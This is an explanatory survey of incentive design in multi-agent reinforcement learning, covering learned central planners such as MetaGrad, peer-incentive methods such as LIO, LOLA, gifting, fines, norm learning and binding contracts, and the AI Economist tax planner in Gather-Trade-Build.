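In other versions of the game, the signal can even lead the planner to reward the wrong action. Yorulmaz and Başar used a Stag Hunt in which each agent gets 1 if both hunt stag and 0.6 if both hunt hare, while an agent that hunts stag alone gets 0 and its partner gets 0.7. If one of two hare hunters switches to stag, the total falls from 1.2 to 0.7. If agents hunt stag a quarter of the time, a one-step planner would calculate that more stag hunting lowers welfare, and would reward them for hunting hare. Yorulmaz and Başar's planner avoids this problem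 because it computes a target first and then pays agents to move there. In 20 runs of their experiment, the agents followed the planner's recommendations after the first few updates, but the recommendations improved more slowly.

The last row of the table matters most for use outside a simulation. In the other rows, the planner had the exact expected payoffs of the agents' policies. In the last row, it had to estimate them from the rounds it observed, and cooperation fell sharply in two of the three games. It also spent four to eleven times as much per round, for example 3.31 instead of 0.77 in the prisoner's dilemma.

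With exact values, the method did extend to a prisoner's dilemma with ten agents, who learned to cooperate with high probability. It did much worse in a game with several steps, the Coin Game on a 3×3 grid, which Baumann (2022) tested in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*. In this game, an agent gets 1 for any coin it picks up, but the other agent loses 2 if the coin has the wrong color. Two agents that take every coin average zero reward. In five runs of 250,000 episodes, total reward usually ended somewhat above zero, but the runs varied widely and none reached full cooperation. In one run, one agent scored far below zero. Baumann tentatively suggests that the planner rewarded or punished agents for picking up coins regardless of color. Ivanov and colleagues came close to the optimum with contracts, but in a milder Coin Game, where taking the wrong coin deprives the other agent of a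 reward without inflicting a loss.

### MetaGrad

Yang and colleagues designed MetaGrad for games with many steps. Its incentive function is a neural network that takes in the state of the game and the agents' actions and outputs the payments. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The agents play an episode and collect their ordinary rewards plus the payments.
2. Each agent updates its policy from that episode. The planner repeats the calculation on a copy, so it can work out how each new parameter depends on the payments, and so on η.
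3. The agents play a fresh episode with their new policies.
4. From the fresh episode, the planner estimates how welfare depends on the agents' new parameters. It multiplies this by the result of step 2, adds up over the agents, subtracts the effect of η on the cost, and adjusts η.
5. The fresh episode becomes the agents' training data for the next round.

The product in step 4 has the same two factors as Baumann's rule, but Baumann's planner predicts the agents' update and approximates its effect from their old policies, while MetaGrad measures welfare after the agents have updated. The agents' rewards only have to be smooth as a function of the payments, so the ordinary rewards can follow any rules, including abrupt ones such as a door that is either open or shut.

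In all their experiments, Yang and colleagues let the planner adjust η after every update by the agents. They argue that only the final incentive matters, so the planner need not wait for the agents to find best responses to each provisional one. This saves a great deal of training, but it removes the gap between the planner's and agents' learning speeds that many convergence proofs require, so the case for MetaGrad rests on experiments.

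### Escape Room

In the game Escape Room, n agents start in a room with a lever and a door. The door opens only if m of them pull the lever. An agent receives a reward of 10 for leaving through the open door and −1 for pulling the lever or moving to the closed door. The episode ends when an agent escapes or after five steps. Agents gain nothing by pulling the lever themselves, so selfish learners either stay where they are or go to the closed door.

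With five agents and two needed at the lever, the best possible total is 3 × 10 − 2 × 1 = 28. The planner has to give the two at the lever slightly more than 1 each, so its best score after subtracting these rewards is about 26. With ten agents and five needed at the lever, its best score is about 50 − 5 − 5 = 40. MetaGrad converged to roughly these scores in both games, over eight independent runs. In a smaller game with two agents, it gave the agent that ended up at the lever a little over 1 in most episodes and learned to give nothing to the one that escaped.

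Yang and colleagues tested the black-box planner on several versions of the task with five agents. In the simplest, it could attach a payment of either 0 or 1.1 to each of an agent's three possible moves, giving eight combinations, one of which was right. Only one run in eight succeeded, and that run used the same random seed as the search for the planner's settings. The planner could easily try the right combination, so the size of the search cannot explain the failures. It could not identify that combination as right because the benefit came in later episodes.

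Baumann's planner also did worse than MetaGrad in the version with two agents. It learned more slowly and became unstable, so Yang and colleagues stopped its runs after 6,000 episodes. They gave it a one-layer network to match Baumann's published code, and a planner designed for this game might have done better.

MetaGrad's own success depends on how it handles the cost. The planner uses a separate learning rate for the cost, about a thirteenth of its main one in Escape Room, which has much the same effect as the weight of 0.1 in the example above. *Large Legislative Models* (Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that MetaGrad fails in a closely related version of Escape Room if the cost is left out. The planner raised the payments for both pulling the lever and going to the door to the maximum, and the agents did not learn to open the door. The weight on the cost must therefore be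 small enough that the planner still pays the agents, but large enough to keep it from paying for the wrong action.

Gasztowtt and colleagues also replaced MetaGrad's neural network with three adjustable numbers, one payment for each move, and this version performed just as well. Escape Room therefore tests whether a planner can find the right payments, but it provides no evidence that the planner can adapt them to circumstances, which is the main reason to use a network.

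The agents' initial behavior probably matters too. An agent that pulls the lever when nobody else does loses 1 and helps no one. Untrained agents choose roughly at random, and if each of five agents picks one of the three places with equal probability, there is a 40% chance that exactly one of the other four is at the lever. One more agent pulling it would then open the door, so a planner that looks one step ahead calculates a large benefit from adding that agent. If the agents had already learned to stay put, the calculated benefit would be almost zero.

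### Cleanup

Cleanup has the same conflict in a setting closer to a video game. Agents move around a grid with a river on one side and an apple patch on the other, and an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in the river, and at the start there is too much waste for any to grow. An agent can clear waste with a cleaning beam, but it has to go to the river to do so, and meanwhile the others can collect the apples.

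Yang and colleagues used a 7×7 map with two agents and ran each method ten times. The planner saw the whole map and which agents had fired their beams, and it set payments for firing the beam, collecting an apple and doing anything else. Under MetaGrad, one agent cleaned the river for payment while the other collected apples, and welfare was high. Under the black-box planner, both agents fired the beam occasionally but then competed for any apple that appeared, and welfare stayed low.

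A payment too small to make cleaning worthwhile produces no apples, so the black-box planner gets no feedback from it. MetaGrad can detect a small shift toward cleaning, provided that the agents sometimes clean. In this experiment they did, because they chose a random action at least 5% of the time throughout training, and much more often at the beginning. Agents that had stopped exploring would give the planner less information.

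### What the planner has to know

MetaGrad needs the agents' policy parameters and the gradients of their updates, which normally only the agents' developers have. Baumann and colleagues point out that agents may have reason to conceal how they work. Both groups suggest that the planner could fit a model to each agent's observed behavior and differentiate through that model, but neither tested this with a central planner. The planner would also need the agents' learning rule, and errors in its model would add to the estimation errors that already hurt Baumann's planner.

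*Incentive Design without Hypergradients* adjusts incentives without using the agents' private information, but it requires a social cost that is smooth and bowl-shaped. The Escape Room game doesn't meet this requirement because welfare jumps when the last agent needed at the lever arrives.

The experimenters also built some of their knowledge of the answer into the planner. In Escape Room they limited payments to between 0 and 2 because they knew anything above 1 would be enough. They chose MetaGrad's settings by training with 128 candidate combinations and repeatedly discarding the worse half. They did the same for the black-box planner, so the comparison is fair, but a planner for a real population couldn't be tuned this way because there aren't 128 copies of the population to train on.

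MetaGrad's small-game tests used at most ten agents in Escape Room and only two in Cleanup. Gasztowtt and colleagues could not get MetaGrad to work in a harsher version of Cleanup with seven agents. Hua and colleagues report that their learned Pigouvian tax reached the optimum in Escape Room, as MetaGrad did. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) compares MetaGrad's approach with a method that penalizes the planner when the agents' behavior is far from an equilibrium. In a randomly generated game with two players, ten states and five actions each, both methods did better than no incentive, and the penalty method did best.

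Yang and colleagues also report that MetaGrad's taxes beat a black-box planner's in a simulated economy, where nobody knows the best possible tax.

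## Experiments in which agents reward or penalize each other

Without a central planner, the agents have to supply the incentives themselves. In Escape Room, an agent that wants to leave by the door could reward another agent for pulling the lever. But the rewarding agent faces the same delay between reward and response as a planner. Two years before they published MetaGrad, Yang and colleagues designed agents that deal with this delay by predicting how a reward will change the recipient's behavior after its next learning update.

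### Learning to Incentivize Others

Their method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), gives every agent an incentive function that is separate from its policy. The incentive function is a neural network that takes in what the agent observes and what all the others do, and outputs a reward for each of them, between zero and a cap of 2 or 3. An agent cannot reward itself or fine anyone. Training follows the same steps as MetaGrad's. After the agents have updated their policies and played a fresh episode, each agent differentiates through the others' updates and adjusts its incentive function to increase

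> (its own ordinary return in the fresh episode) − w × (the rewards it gave in the first episode).

MetaGrad's planner maximizes everyone's welfare, whereas a LIO agent maximizes only its own return, so it learns to reward others only if the resulting change in their behavior benefits it. The weight w sets how heavily the agent is penalized for giving rewards. This penalty affects only the incentive function, not the policy that chooses the agent's moves.

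Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In their version, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Cooperating therefore costs an agent 1 and gains the other agent 2. Suppose agent A gives agent B a reward of c for cooperating and d for defecting. Apart from constants for discounting, B's next update changes its probability of cooperating by

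> λ(c − d − 1),

where λ is B's learning rate. Since B's cooperation is worth 2 to A, this update changes A's return by 2λ(c − d − 1). A therefore always gains by raising c and lowering d, whatever the two agents are currently doing. At first B still learns to defect, but once c − d exceeds 1, every update makes B more likely to cooperate. B's incentives have the same effect on A.

In 20 runs of 60,000 episodes, pairs of LIO agents came close to the best joint reward of −2. But w was zero in both the proof and this experiment, so the rewards cost the giver nothing. If the agents counted the full cost, they would usually cut the payments before the payments could take effect, as the planner did in the previous section's example.

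### Escape Room and Cleanup

Yang and colleagues also tested LIO in Escape Room, where giving a reward did count against the giver. The best total is 10 − 1 = 9 with two agents and one needed at the lever, and 10 − 2 = 8 with three agents and two needed at the lever. Groups of LIO agents came close to both totals, again over 20 runs. The agents that ended up at the lever had received rewards from the others for pulling it, while those that left by the door had received almost none. A version in which each agent estimated the others' policies from their behavior also solved both games, but more slowly. Each agent still needed access to the others' observations and rewards.

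For comparison, Yang and colleagues trained ordinary policy-gradient agents that could give rewards as an action. These agents sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs, as expected if each agent judges a gift only by what happens in the same episode. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because these agents received the full penalty for giving, while LIO's incentive function learned from that penalty at a tenth of its main learning rate.

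Two LIO agents played Cleanup on 7×7 and 10×10 maps, with five runs of each method. One agent specialized in cleaning the river, while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they received nearly as much total reward as agents trained centrally to maximize their joint reward. Agents with a give-reward action also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples.

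Yang and colleagues tested the harvester's incentive function on scripted agents to find out which actions it rewarded. At several points up to episode 35,000, it gave much larger rewards to an agent that cleaned successfully than to one that fired the cleaning beam and missed. After 40,000 episodes, it rewarded misses too. The harvester's real partner almost always cleaned successfully by then, so the harvester had probably forgotten the difference because it saw too few misses. A partner that started to miss could then have received rewards without cleaning.

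The weight w was only 0.0001 in Cleanup. Yang and colleagues leave open how to adjust it so that the cost does not end incentives too early. Another open problem is that recipients cannot refuse a reward.

### Influence through ordinary moves

An agent can also influence what others learn without paying them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it can defect whenever the other agent has just defected, so that the other learns that defection doesn't pay. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), a method from 2018, trains agents to exert this kind of influence, which researchers call opponent shaping. Write J₁ for agent 1's ordinary return and Δθ₂ for the next update of agent 2's policy. The two methods then choose different things:

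In LOLA, agent 1 chooses its policy θ₁ to increase J₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂(θ₁)), while in LIO it chooses its incentive function η₁ to increase J₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂(η₁)).

A LOLA agent has to use the same moves to earn reward and to influence the other agent, whereas LIO agents can also influence each other by giving rewards directly. LOLA predicts the other agent's learning update, while LIO measures the effect of the update after it happens.

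LIO and LOLA did about equally well in the prisoner's dilemma. In Escape Room, Yang and colleagues also gave the LOLA agents a give-reward move, but these agents succeeded only sometimes. In a version where one agent could only pull the lever and the other could only use the door, LOLA found the cooperative solution in 2 of 20 runs. A variant of LIO that did not wait for the recipient's update also did worse than LIO in this version and gave more reward than necessary. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* introduces a successor to LOLA that needs no model of how the other agent learns.

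Agents can also punish each other through ordinary moves, without any special training method. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) reports that sellers in a pricing game do this when trained by Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the value of each action. One period after a rival cuts its price, a seller cuts its own by 1.3 times as much, and the rival ends up worse off. In this game, cooperation between the sellers harms their customers.

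*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) tests whether such agents respond to the threat of punishment. It paired 2,048 trained agents with an opponent that permanently stopped cooperating after the first undercut. Within four periods, 77% of the agents had undercut it, and they never returned to cooperation. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, because an agent can react to price cuts without having learned to avoid provoking a reaction. But cooperation between two trained agents is weak evidence that either deters the other.

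### Gifts

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether ordinary learners would make good use of gifts. Ten agents played Harvest, a game in which apples grow back more slowly when fewer are left nearby, and not at all where none are left. An agent could tag others with a beam, which removed them for 25 steps, or give a total of 1 to the agents within range. Lupu and Precup compared three rules for gifts:

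- Under the zero-sum rule, the giver lost 1.
- Under a fixed budget, each agent could give away up to 40 per episode at no cost to itself.
- Under a replenishable budget, each agent received 1 to give away for every 2 apples it collected.

Without gifts, returns collapsed between about episode 1,500 and episode 3,500 because the agents stripped the apples too quickly. Returns recovered when the agents tagged each other often enough to reduce the number of harvesters. The same collapse happened under the two budget rules. Only agents with zero-sum gifts avoided it, and they reached their final performance nearly 2,000 episodes earlier than the others.

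The gifts seem to have helped largely by accident. Early in training, agents often chose moves at random, so they gave unintended gifts and lost 1 whenever someone was in range. Lupu and Precup think that agents learned to tag their neighbors to avoid these losses, so they could already use the beam well when the apples began to run out. For most of the collapse period, these agents fired about a quarter as often as agents without gifts, but more accurately. Agents trained with zero-sum gifts also showed some evidence of greater restraint. When Lupu and Precup disabled both beams, those from the middle of training harvested more sustainably than agents trained without such gifts. By the end of training they were as greedy as the rest, and agents had stopped giving gifts under all three rules, apart from attempts with an empty budget.

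In a single round, an agent always does better by keeping a gift than by giving it. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, cite a proof that gifting leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged. Gifts can still help agents reach a good equilibrium that already exists. In a Stag Hunt in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021), agents gave to each other early in training, which reduced the risk of hunting, and then learned to hunt together. The same paper notes that repeated games may gain new equilibria, in which an agent's behavior depends on receiving a gift. Lupu and Precup's agents could not tell each other apart, so they could not reward generous agents and exclude the rest.

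*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) describes a later design in which each agent gives away shares of its reward according to its inferred relationship with each recipient, so it doesn't have to discover that giving is profitable. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) points out that research on gifting treats gifts only as numbers added to a reward, never as resources that the recipient needs for its task.

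### Fines and the second-order problem

Suppose five agents each decide whether to put 1 into a pool, and the game triples the pool and divides it equally among all five. Each contribution returns 0.6 to every agent, so the contributor loses 0.4 and the others gain 0.6 each. A fine of more than 0.4 would make a selfish agent contribute. But if one agent pays to impose the fine, the other three contributors also gain 0.6 each without paying to punish. Every agent would therefore rather leave the punishing to someone else, which is called the second-order free-rider problem.

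In *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien give the fine to the agent that imposes it. Each agent chooses its own move and names a move to penalize. If its partner makes the named move, the partner loses 2 points of reward and the agent gains them. A fine of 2 worked best of those tested. In their prisoner's dilemma, agents get 1 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and a lone cooperator gets −0.5. Over 100 runs, pairs of Q-learners that could penalize each other consistently cooperated after about 500 rounds. Without penalties, some pairs ended up defecting. Schmid and colleagues also report that penalties increased cooperation in groups of up to 128 agents.

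This result is less secure than it looks, because agents can also penalize cooperation. Once both agents cooperate, each would gain 2 per round by naming "cooperate" as the move to penalize, which would make defecting the better choice for its partner. In the only equilibrium of a single round, each agent cooperates just half the time and penalizes defection with probability 0.625. The two-player learners had no memory of earlier rounds, so repetition does not explain their cooperation either. Their cooperation probably depends on how these particular agents learn.

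*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested the method in four grid games, with five runs each, and it also did poorly there. In three of the games, its agents earned less in total than ordinary learners that had a punishing move. Tang and colleagues attribute this to agents pursuing the reward for penalizing others and neglecting the game itself.

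In Tang and colleagues' own method, punishing costs the punisher as much as it costs the target in the grid games. Each agent first trains a network to recognize which actions of another agent would hurt it most. It then punishes those actions in proportion to the harm, and does so less often if earlier punishments have not reduced them. In the pool game, a free rider faces fines from four others, so contributing pays if the fine δ satisfies

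> 4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1.

In experiments, agents cooperated fully at a fine of 0.3 or more, even when the punisher lost 1.4 for each punishment. At a fine of 0.2, they cooperated fully only if the punisher lost 0.4 or less.

The method also earned the most reward in all four grid games. Recognizing the right actions was essential. In a version of the Coin Game, total reward fell from 24.6 to about 0 when Tang and colleagues replaced the trained network with an untrained one. Punishing less often when punishment was ineffective made almost no difference when all the agents used the method, because they soon stopped defecting, but it did reduce losses against an opponent that always defected.

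However, Tang and colleagues do not show that selfish agents would choose to punish. Their proof compares contributing with not contributing, and in both cases it subtracts the same amount for the reward an agent expects to give up by punishing others, so that amount cancels out. An agent that contributed but stopped punishing would keep that reward, but agents cannot make this choice because a fixed formula decides when they punish. When ordinary learners could choose whether to punish, they failed to cooperate in any of the four grid games.

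### Learning what the group punishes

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) reward agents for punishing others only when the punishment follows the group's existing practice. In one of their two games, sixteen agents plant and eat berries of three colors. Each color grows faster as its share of the berries increases, so the group does best if everyone plants the same color. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and half from green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. Agents can zap each other with a beam. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second soon afterward reduces its reward by 10 and temporarily removes it from the game.

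A public record lists every time one agent could have zapped another, along with what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Each agent trains a classifier on this record to predict which behavior the group punishes. The agent then receives a built-in reward for zapping when the classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it does not.

On average over 20 runs, the most common color's share of the berries rose above 50%, and agents earned more than ordinary learners even after the losses from punishment. They did not zap less often, so the improvement must have come from using the beam differently. Vinitsky and colleagues found a similar benefit in ten runs of a version of Cleanup where the group must agree on which of two kinds of pollution to remove.

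The method amplifies whatever pattern of punishment arises early in training, so it doesn't ensure that the group adopts a good norm. In some runs of the berry game, the group settled on blue, which no agent prefers. In the Cleanup game, agents that learned only from zaps they had observed themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with the public record.

The researchers also had to stop training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When training continued in the Cleanup game, the group's return rose early and then fell. One possible reason is that once punishment has suppressed a behavior, the classifiers get no more examples of it and stop recognizing it as something the group punishes. LIO's harvester probably lost the ability to tell a hit from a miss in the same way.

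The need for examples may also explain why a pointless rule helped agents learn to enforce and obey rules in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020). In its foraging game, one kind of berry is poisonous, but the harm is delayed. Eating a forbidden berry marks an agent, and others have an incentive to punish marked agents. When the researchers also banned a harmless berry, agents became better at punishing and complying. Later in training they ate fewer forbidden berries, even though twice as many were forbidden. The extra rule gave agents more practice in enforcement early on. An agent that could read the rules might not need this practice.

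Agents can also learn norms without punishment. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents infer the rules by watching experienced agents and then comply. The study leaves open what would motivate an agent that has no built-in reason to comply.

Vinitsky and colleagues' agents have a built-in reward for punishing, so the experiment bypasses the second-order problem. That reward can also distract agents from their task. When Tang and colleagues tested a norm classifier in the Coin Game, both agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins.

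### Binding contracts

Christoffersen and colleagues let agents agree on payments before they act. One agent proposes a contract that specifies who pays whom for which actions, and the payments must add up to zero. If any agent rejects it, all of them play the original game. If all accept, the contract changes their rewards automatically, so nobody can break it. The table shows one agent's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma used to test LIO, with and without a contract under which a defector pays the other agent 1.5.

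| This agent's choice | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | −1 | −3 |
| Defect, no contract | 0 | −2 |
| Cooperate, with contract | −1 | −1.5 |
| Defect, with contract | −1.5 | −2 |

Under the contract, cooperating is better whatever the other agent does. Both agents expect −2 without it and −1 with it, so both accept.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents observe the full state of the game and the proposer can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximizes the group's total reward. The other agents will reject any contract that gives them less than they would earn without one, so the proposer can earn at most the highest possible total minus what the others would earn without a contract. It can earn this much with a contract that deters every departure from the best joint behavior,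 so it has no reason to propose a less efficient one.

The proof also implies that the proposer takes the entire gain. In the example, it could demand a signing fee of 1, which would leave the other agent with −2, the same as it would get without a contract. Limits on transfers could make the outcome fairer but might reduce total reward. The result fails if more than one agent can make proposals, because an agent may then propose a contract that improves its bargaining position for the next one.

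In experiments with two, four and eight agents, ordinary reinforcement learning found good contracts in the prisoner's dilemma but struggled in larger versions of Cleanup. This is probably because agents cannot tell how good a contract is until they have learned to act under it. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore split training into two stages. In the first, which takes up nine tenths of training, agents learn to play under randomly chosen contracts. In the second, they stop changing how they play and learn only which contracts to propose and accept.

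With this training, agents earned more in total than selfish agents or agents that could give gifts in all the grid and traffic games, except for Harvest with two agents. There the map was so large that the agents rarely got in each other's way, and selfish agents did best. In most of these games, agents with contracts also did at least as well as a single controller trained to act for all the agents. Each result comes from five runs.

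The researchers chose in advance what the contracts could pay for. In Cleanup, a contract was a single number between 0 and 0.2, the payment for each piece of waste removed, so the agents only had to learn the size of that payment. The second stage of training also relaxed the unanimity rule by requiring approval from only two randomly chosen agents besides the proposer, even in a group of eight.

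### Who pays and who can refuse

The table compares the designs. Its last column shows why agents in each design reward or punish others, which determines how the design deals with the second-order problem.

| Design | Who bears the cost | Can the target refuse? | What agents must observe | Reason to pay or punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIO | Giver, at a reduced weight | No | Others' actions, and their policies or the data to estimate them | Recipient's later behavior benefits the giver |
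| Zero-sum gifts | Giver, in full | No | Whether anyone is in range | None that lasts |
| Fines paid to the punisher | Target | No | Partner's action | Punisher keeps the fine |
| Public sanctions | Target, and punisher through lost time | No | Every sanction in the group | Built-in reward |
| Adaptive punishment | Punisher and target | No | Others' actions, within range | Fixed formula |
| Contracts | Whoever the contract names | Yes, before play | State and actions on which payments depend | The agreement is binding |

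The second-order problem also applies to LIO's positive rewards. If one cleaner benefits several harvesters, each harvester would rather let the others reward the cleaner. Yang and colleagues tested Cleanup with only one harvester, so this conflict could not arise. It also could not arise in Escape Room with three agents, where two are at the lever and only one is left to reward them. A contract can avoid the problem by requiring each beneficiary to provide a share of the reward, as Christoffersen and colleagues' Cleanup contracts do.

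An agent may have reason to refuse a reward, because the reward also changes what it learns. Yang and colleagues found that an ordinary learner paired with a LIO agent could keep pulling the lever after the rewards it received no longer made up for the penalty for pulling it (discussed in a later section). *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) studies this kind of exploitation, in which sending rewards lets some agents take advantage of others' cooperation. An agent offered a contract can reject a bad one, provided it can predict how everyone will behave if it accepts.

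All the designs with payments or fines also need a way for one agent's decision to change another agent's reward, which the programmer provides in a simulation. In the real world, agents would need a payment system, and binding contracts would need an enforcer. The enforcer would hold much of the power that a central planner needs, although it would not have to work out the right incentives itself.

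## The AI Economist: a tax planner in a simulated economy

The AI Economist is a black-box planner that learns income tax rates by trial and error while simulated workers learn how to earn. Zheng and colleagues, most of them at Salesforce, released a first version in 2020 and published the full study in *Science Advances* in 2022. They compared the learned tax with no tax, a simplified US federal income tax, and a tax based on a well-known economic formula.

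### Gather-Trade-Build

The main simulation, Gather-Trade-Build, is a grid on which four or ten agents collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses. A house uses one unit of each material and earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the agent's fixed building skill. These coins come from an outside market that the simulation does not model, so building creates income, while trade only transfers coins between agents. To trade, an agent offers to buy or sell one unit of wood or stone for 0 to 10 coins. The simulation matches compatible offers, and unmatched offers expire after 50 steps.

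Everything an agent does costs labor. In the settings that Zheng and colleagues listed in 2021, a move costs 0.21, gathering a unit of material 0.21, an offer to trade 0.05 and building a house 2.1. Each agent learns to maximize its utility,

> (C^0.77 − 1) / 0.77 − L,

where C is the number of coins it holds and L is all the labor it has done so far. The exponent makes each further coin worth less than the one before. The next coin adds about 0.35 to the utility of an agent with 100 coins, and 0.20 to that of an agent with 1,000.

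An episode lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets, in steps of 5 percentage points, which gives it 1.8 billion possible schedules. At the end of the year, each agent pays tax on the coins it has gained, and all the agents receive equal shares of the revenue. The bracket boundaries match the US federal ones, with one coin standing for $1,000. Under the US rates, an agent that gains 100 coins pays 10% on the first 9.7, 12% on the next 29.8, 22% on the next 44.7 and 24% on the last 15.8, for a total of 18.2 coins.

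With four agents, each agent gets back a quarter of the tax it pays, so a marginal rate of 50% takes only 37.5% of its next coin. That can still be enough to make it stop working. Suppose an agent has 100 coins and earns 12 per house. If it gathers its own materials, building a house takes at least 2.94 units of labor. The coins from the house add 4.1 to its utility without a tax, but only 2.6 at a rate of 50%.

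The planner observes every agent's coins and materials, last year's incomes, and the state of the market. It cannot observe skill or labor, and it must apply the same schedule to everyone. Agents observe the current tax rates, the market, their own skill and belongings, and the part of the map around them.

### Two definitions of welfare

Zheng and colleagues trained separate planners for two social welfare functions. The first multiplies productivity, the total number of coins, by equality, which they derive from the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. For N agents, the Gini index is the sum of the differences between all pairs of holdings, divided by N times the total. Then

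> equality = 1 − Gini × N / (N − 1),

which is 1 if everyone holds the same amount and 0 if one agent holds everything.

Suppose four agents hold 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins. The differences between the agents in each of the six pairs add up to 100, so the Gini index is 100/(4 × 100) = 0.25. Equality is 1 − 0.25 × 4/3 = 0.67, and the score is 100 × 0.67 = 67. If another tax reduced output to 80 coins but split them evenly, the score would be 80. The second tax therefore scores higher despite a fifth less output, and with full equality it would still score higher as long as output fell by less than a third.

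The score is also a weighted sum of the agents' holdings, with weights that depend only on each agent's rank. With four agents, the weights from poorest to richest are 2, 1.33, 0.67 and 0. An extra coin for the richest agent therefore adds nothing to the score unless taxes or trade move some of it to the others. The score also leaves out labor, so reducing the agents' work does not in itself raise it.

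The researchers call the second definition utilitarian. It is an average of the agents' utilities, with each agent weighted in inverse proportion to its coins, and it accounts for labor because labor is part of utility. Utilitarians usually weight everyone equally, and Zheng and colleagues used the word in that sense in 2020. The table gives both sets of weights for the example.

| Coins held | Weight on each coin (equality times productivity) | Weight on the agent's utility (utilitarian) |
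|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 1.33 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.12 |

Both definitions strongly favor the poor. The untaxed economy had the highest productivity and the lowest equality in every scenario, so taxes would not help a planner that maximized only output.

### Training agents and planner together

All the agents share one neural network, and the planner has another. The agents can still behave differently from one another because the shared network's inputs include each agent's skill, location and belongings. Both networks learn at the same time by a standard policy-gradient method, but the agents adapt faster. From each batch of experience, their network gets 40 updates, while the planner's gets 4 and uses a learning rate a third as large. Most convergence proofs assume roughly this separation of learning speeds.

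Training easily fails if labor costs, taxes and the planner's training all start at once. An untrained agent that moves at every step does 210 units of labor in an episode and would need about 745 coins to offset that labor. It usually earns far less, so it learns to do nothing. High taxes make this worse by taking coins from the few actions that earn any. Once the agents stop working, the planner can't learn which taxes would encourage work.

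Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced the difficulties one at a time:

1. For the first 50 million steps there is no tax, and labor costs rise gradually to their full level.
2. Taxes then start with a cap of 10% on every rate. The cap rises to 100% over 27 million steps.
3. Meanwhile, a bonus for randomness, known as entropy regularization, keeps the planner's choices close to random, so the agents learn to respond to many different schedules.
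4. This bonus shrinks over 50 million steps, which leaves the planner free to choose the rates that raise welfare. Training with taxes lasts a billion steps in total, or about a million episodes.

Welfare fell at first, while taxes were rising and still random. It began to improve about 30 million steps after taxes started, and swung widely before settling. When the researchers reduced the planner's randomness too quickly, the planner failed to improve welfare because it was learning from agents that did not yet respond sensibly to taxes. For example, if the planner cuts a rate before the agents have learned to work more at lower rates, revenue falls while output stays the same, and the planner learns to avoid a cut that would have helped later.

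The random taxes probably also shorten the delay between incentive and response that made the black-box planner fail in Escape Room. Because agents observe the current rates, an agent that has already trained under thousands of schedules can respond to a new one within the same episode, so the planner gets feedback on its choice in time to learn from it.

### The Saez formula and the one-step economy

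In 2001 the economist Emmanuel Saez derived a formula for the best marginal tax rate at each level of income. Suppose a government slightly raises the rate on a narrow band of income around z. This has two effects:

- Everyone who earns more than z pays a little more, and the government can redistribute the money. The benefit depends on how many people earn more than z, and on how much less their coins count in social welfare than the average person's.
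- People who earn about z now keep less of the next coin, so they work less and the government loses tax on the income they no longer earn.

At the best rate τ, the two effects cancel out. This gives the Saez formula,

> τ = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e).

G is the average welfare weight of people who earn more than z, with weights scaled to average 1 across the whole population. The number a is large when many people earn about z relative to the number who earn more. The elasticity e is the percentage by which income rises when the share of it that people keep rises by 1%.

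Governments can calculate a from income data, and G as well once they have chosen the welfare weights. The elasticity is hard to measure, and it strongly affects the tax rate. If G is 0.4 and a is 2, the formula gives a rate of 43% for an elasticity of 0.4, 26% for 0.87 and 9% for 3.

Zheng and colleagues first tested the planner in an economy simple enough for the formula to apply. Each of 100 agents chooses once how many hours to work. Its income is its hourly wage times its hours, and its utility is its income after tax and redistribution minus 0.0005 × hours^3.5. An agent with a wage of 20 maximizes its utility by working 42 hours with no tax or 32 hours at a tax rate of 50%. The exponent fixes the elasticity at 1/(3.5 − 1) = 0.4 for every agent.

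The learned schedule was very close to the Saez schedule, and welfare did not differ significantly between the two over five runs. Both did much better than the US tax or no tax. The planner can therefore find the right answer in a case where economists know it. But this is an easy case, because each agent makes a single decision and its best choice does not depend on what the others do.

### Gains over the other taxes

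Gather-Trade-Build has neither of these simplifications. The researchers used six scenarios. Two use an open map, one with four agents and one with ten. The other four use different versions of a map divided by water, where some of the ten agents can reach only stone. The table shows the planner's gains over the Saez tax on the open map.

| Welfare measure | 4 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 8% | 2% |
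| Equality times productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

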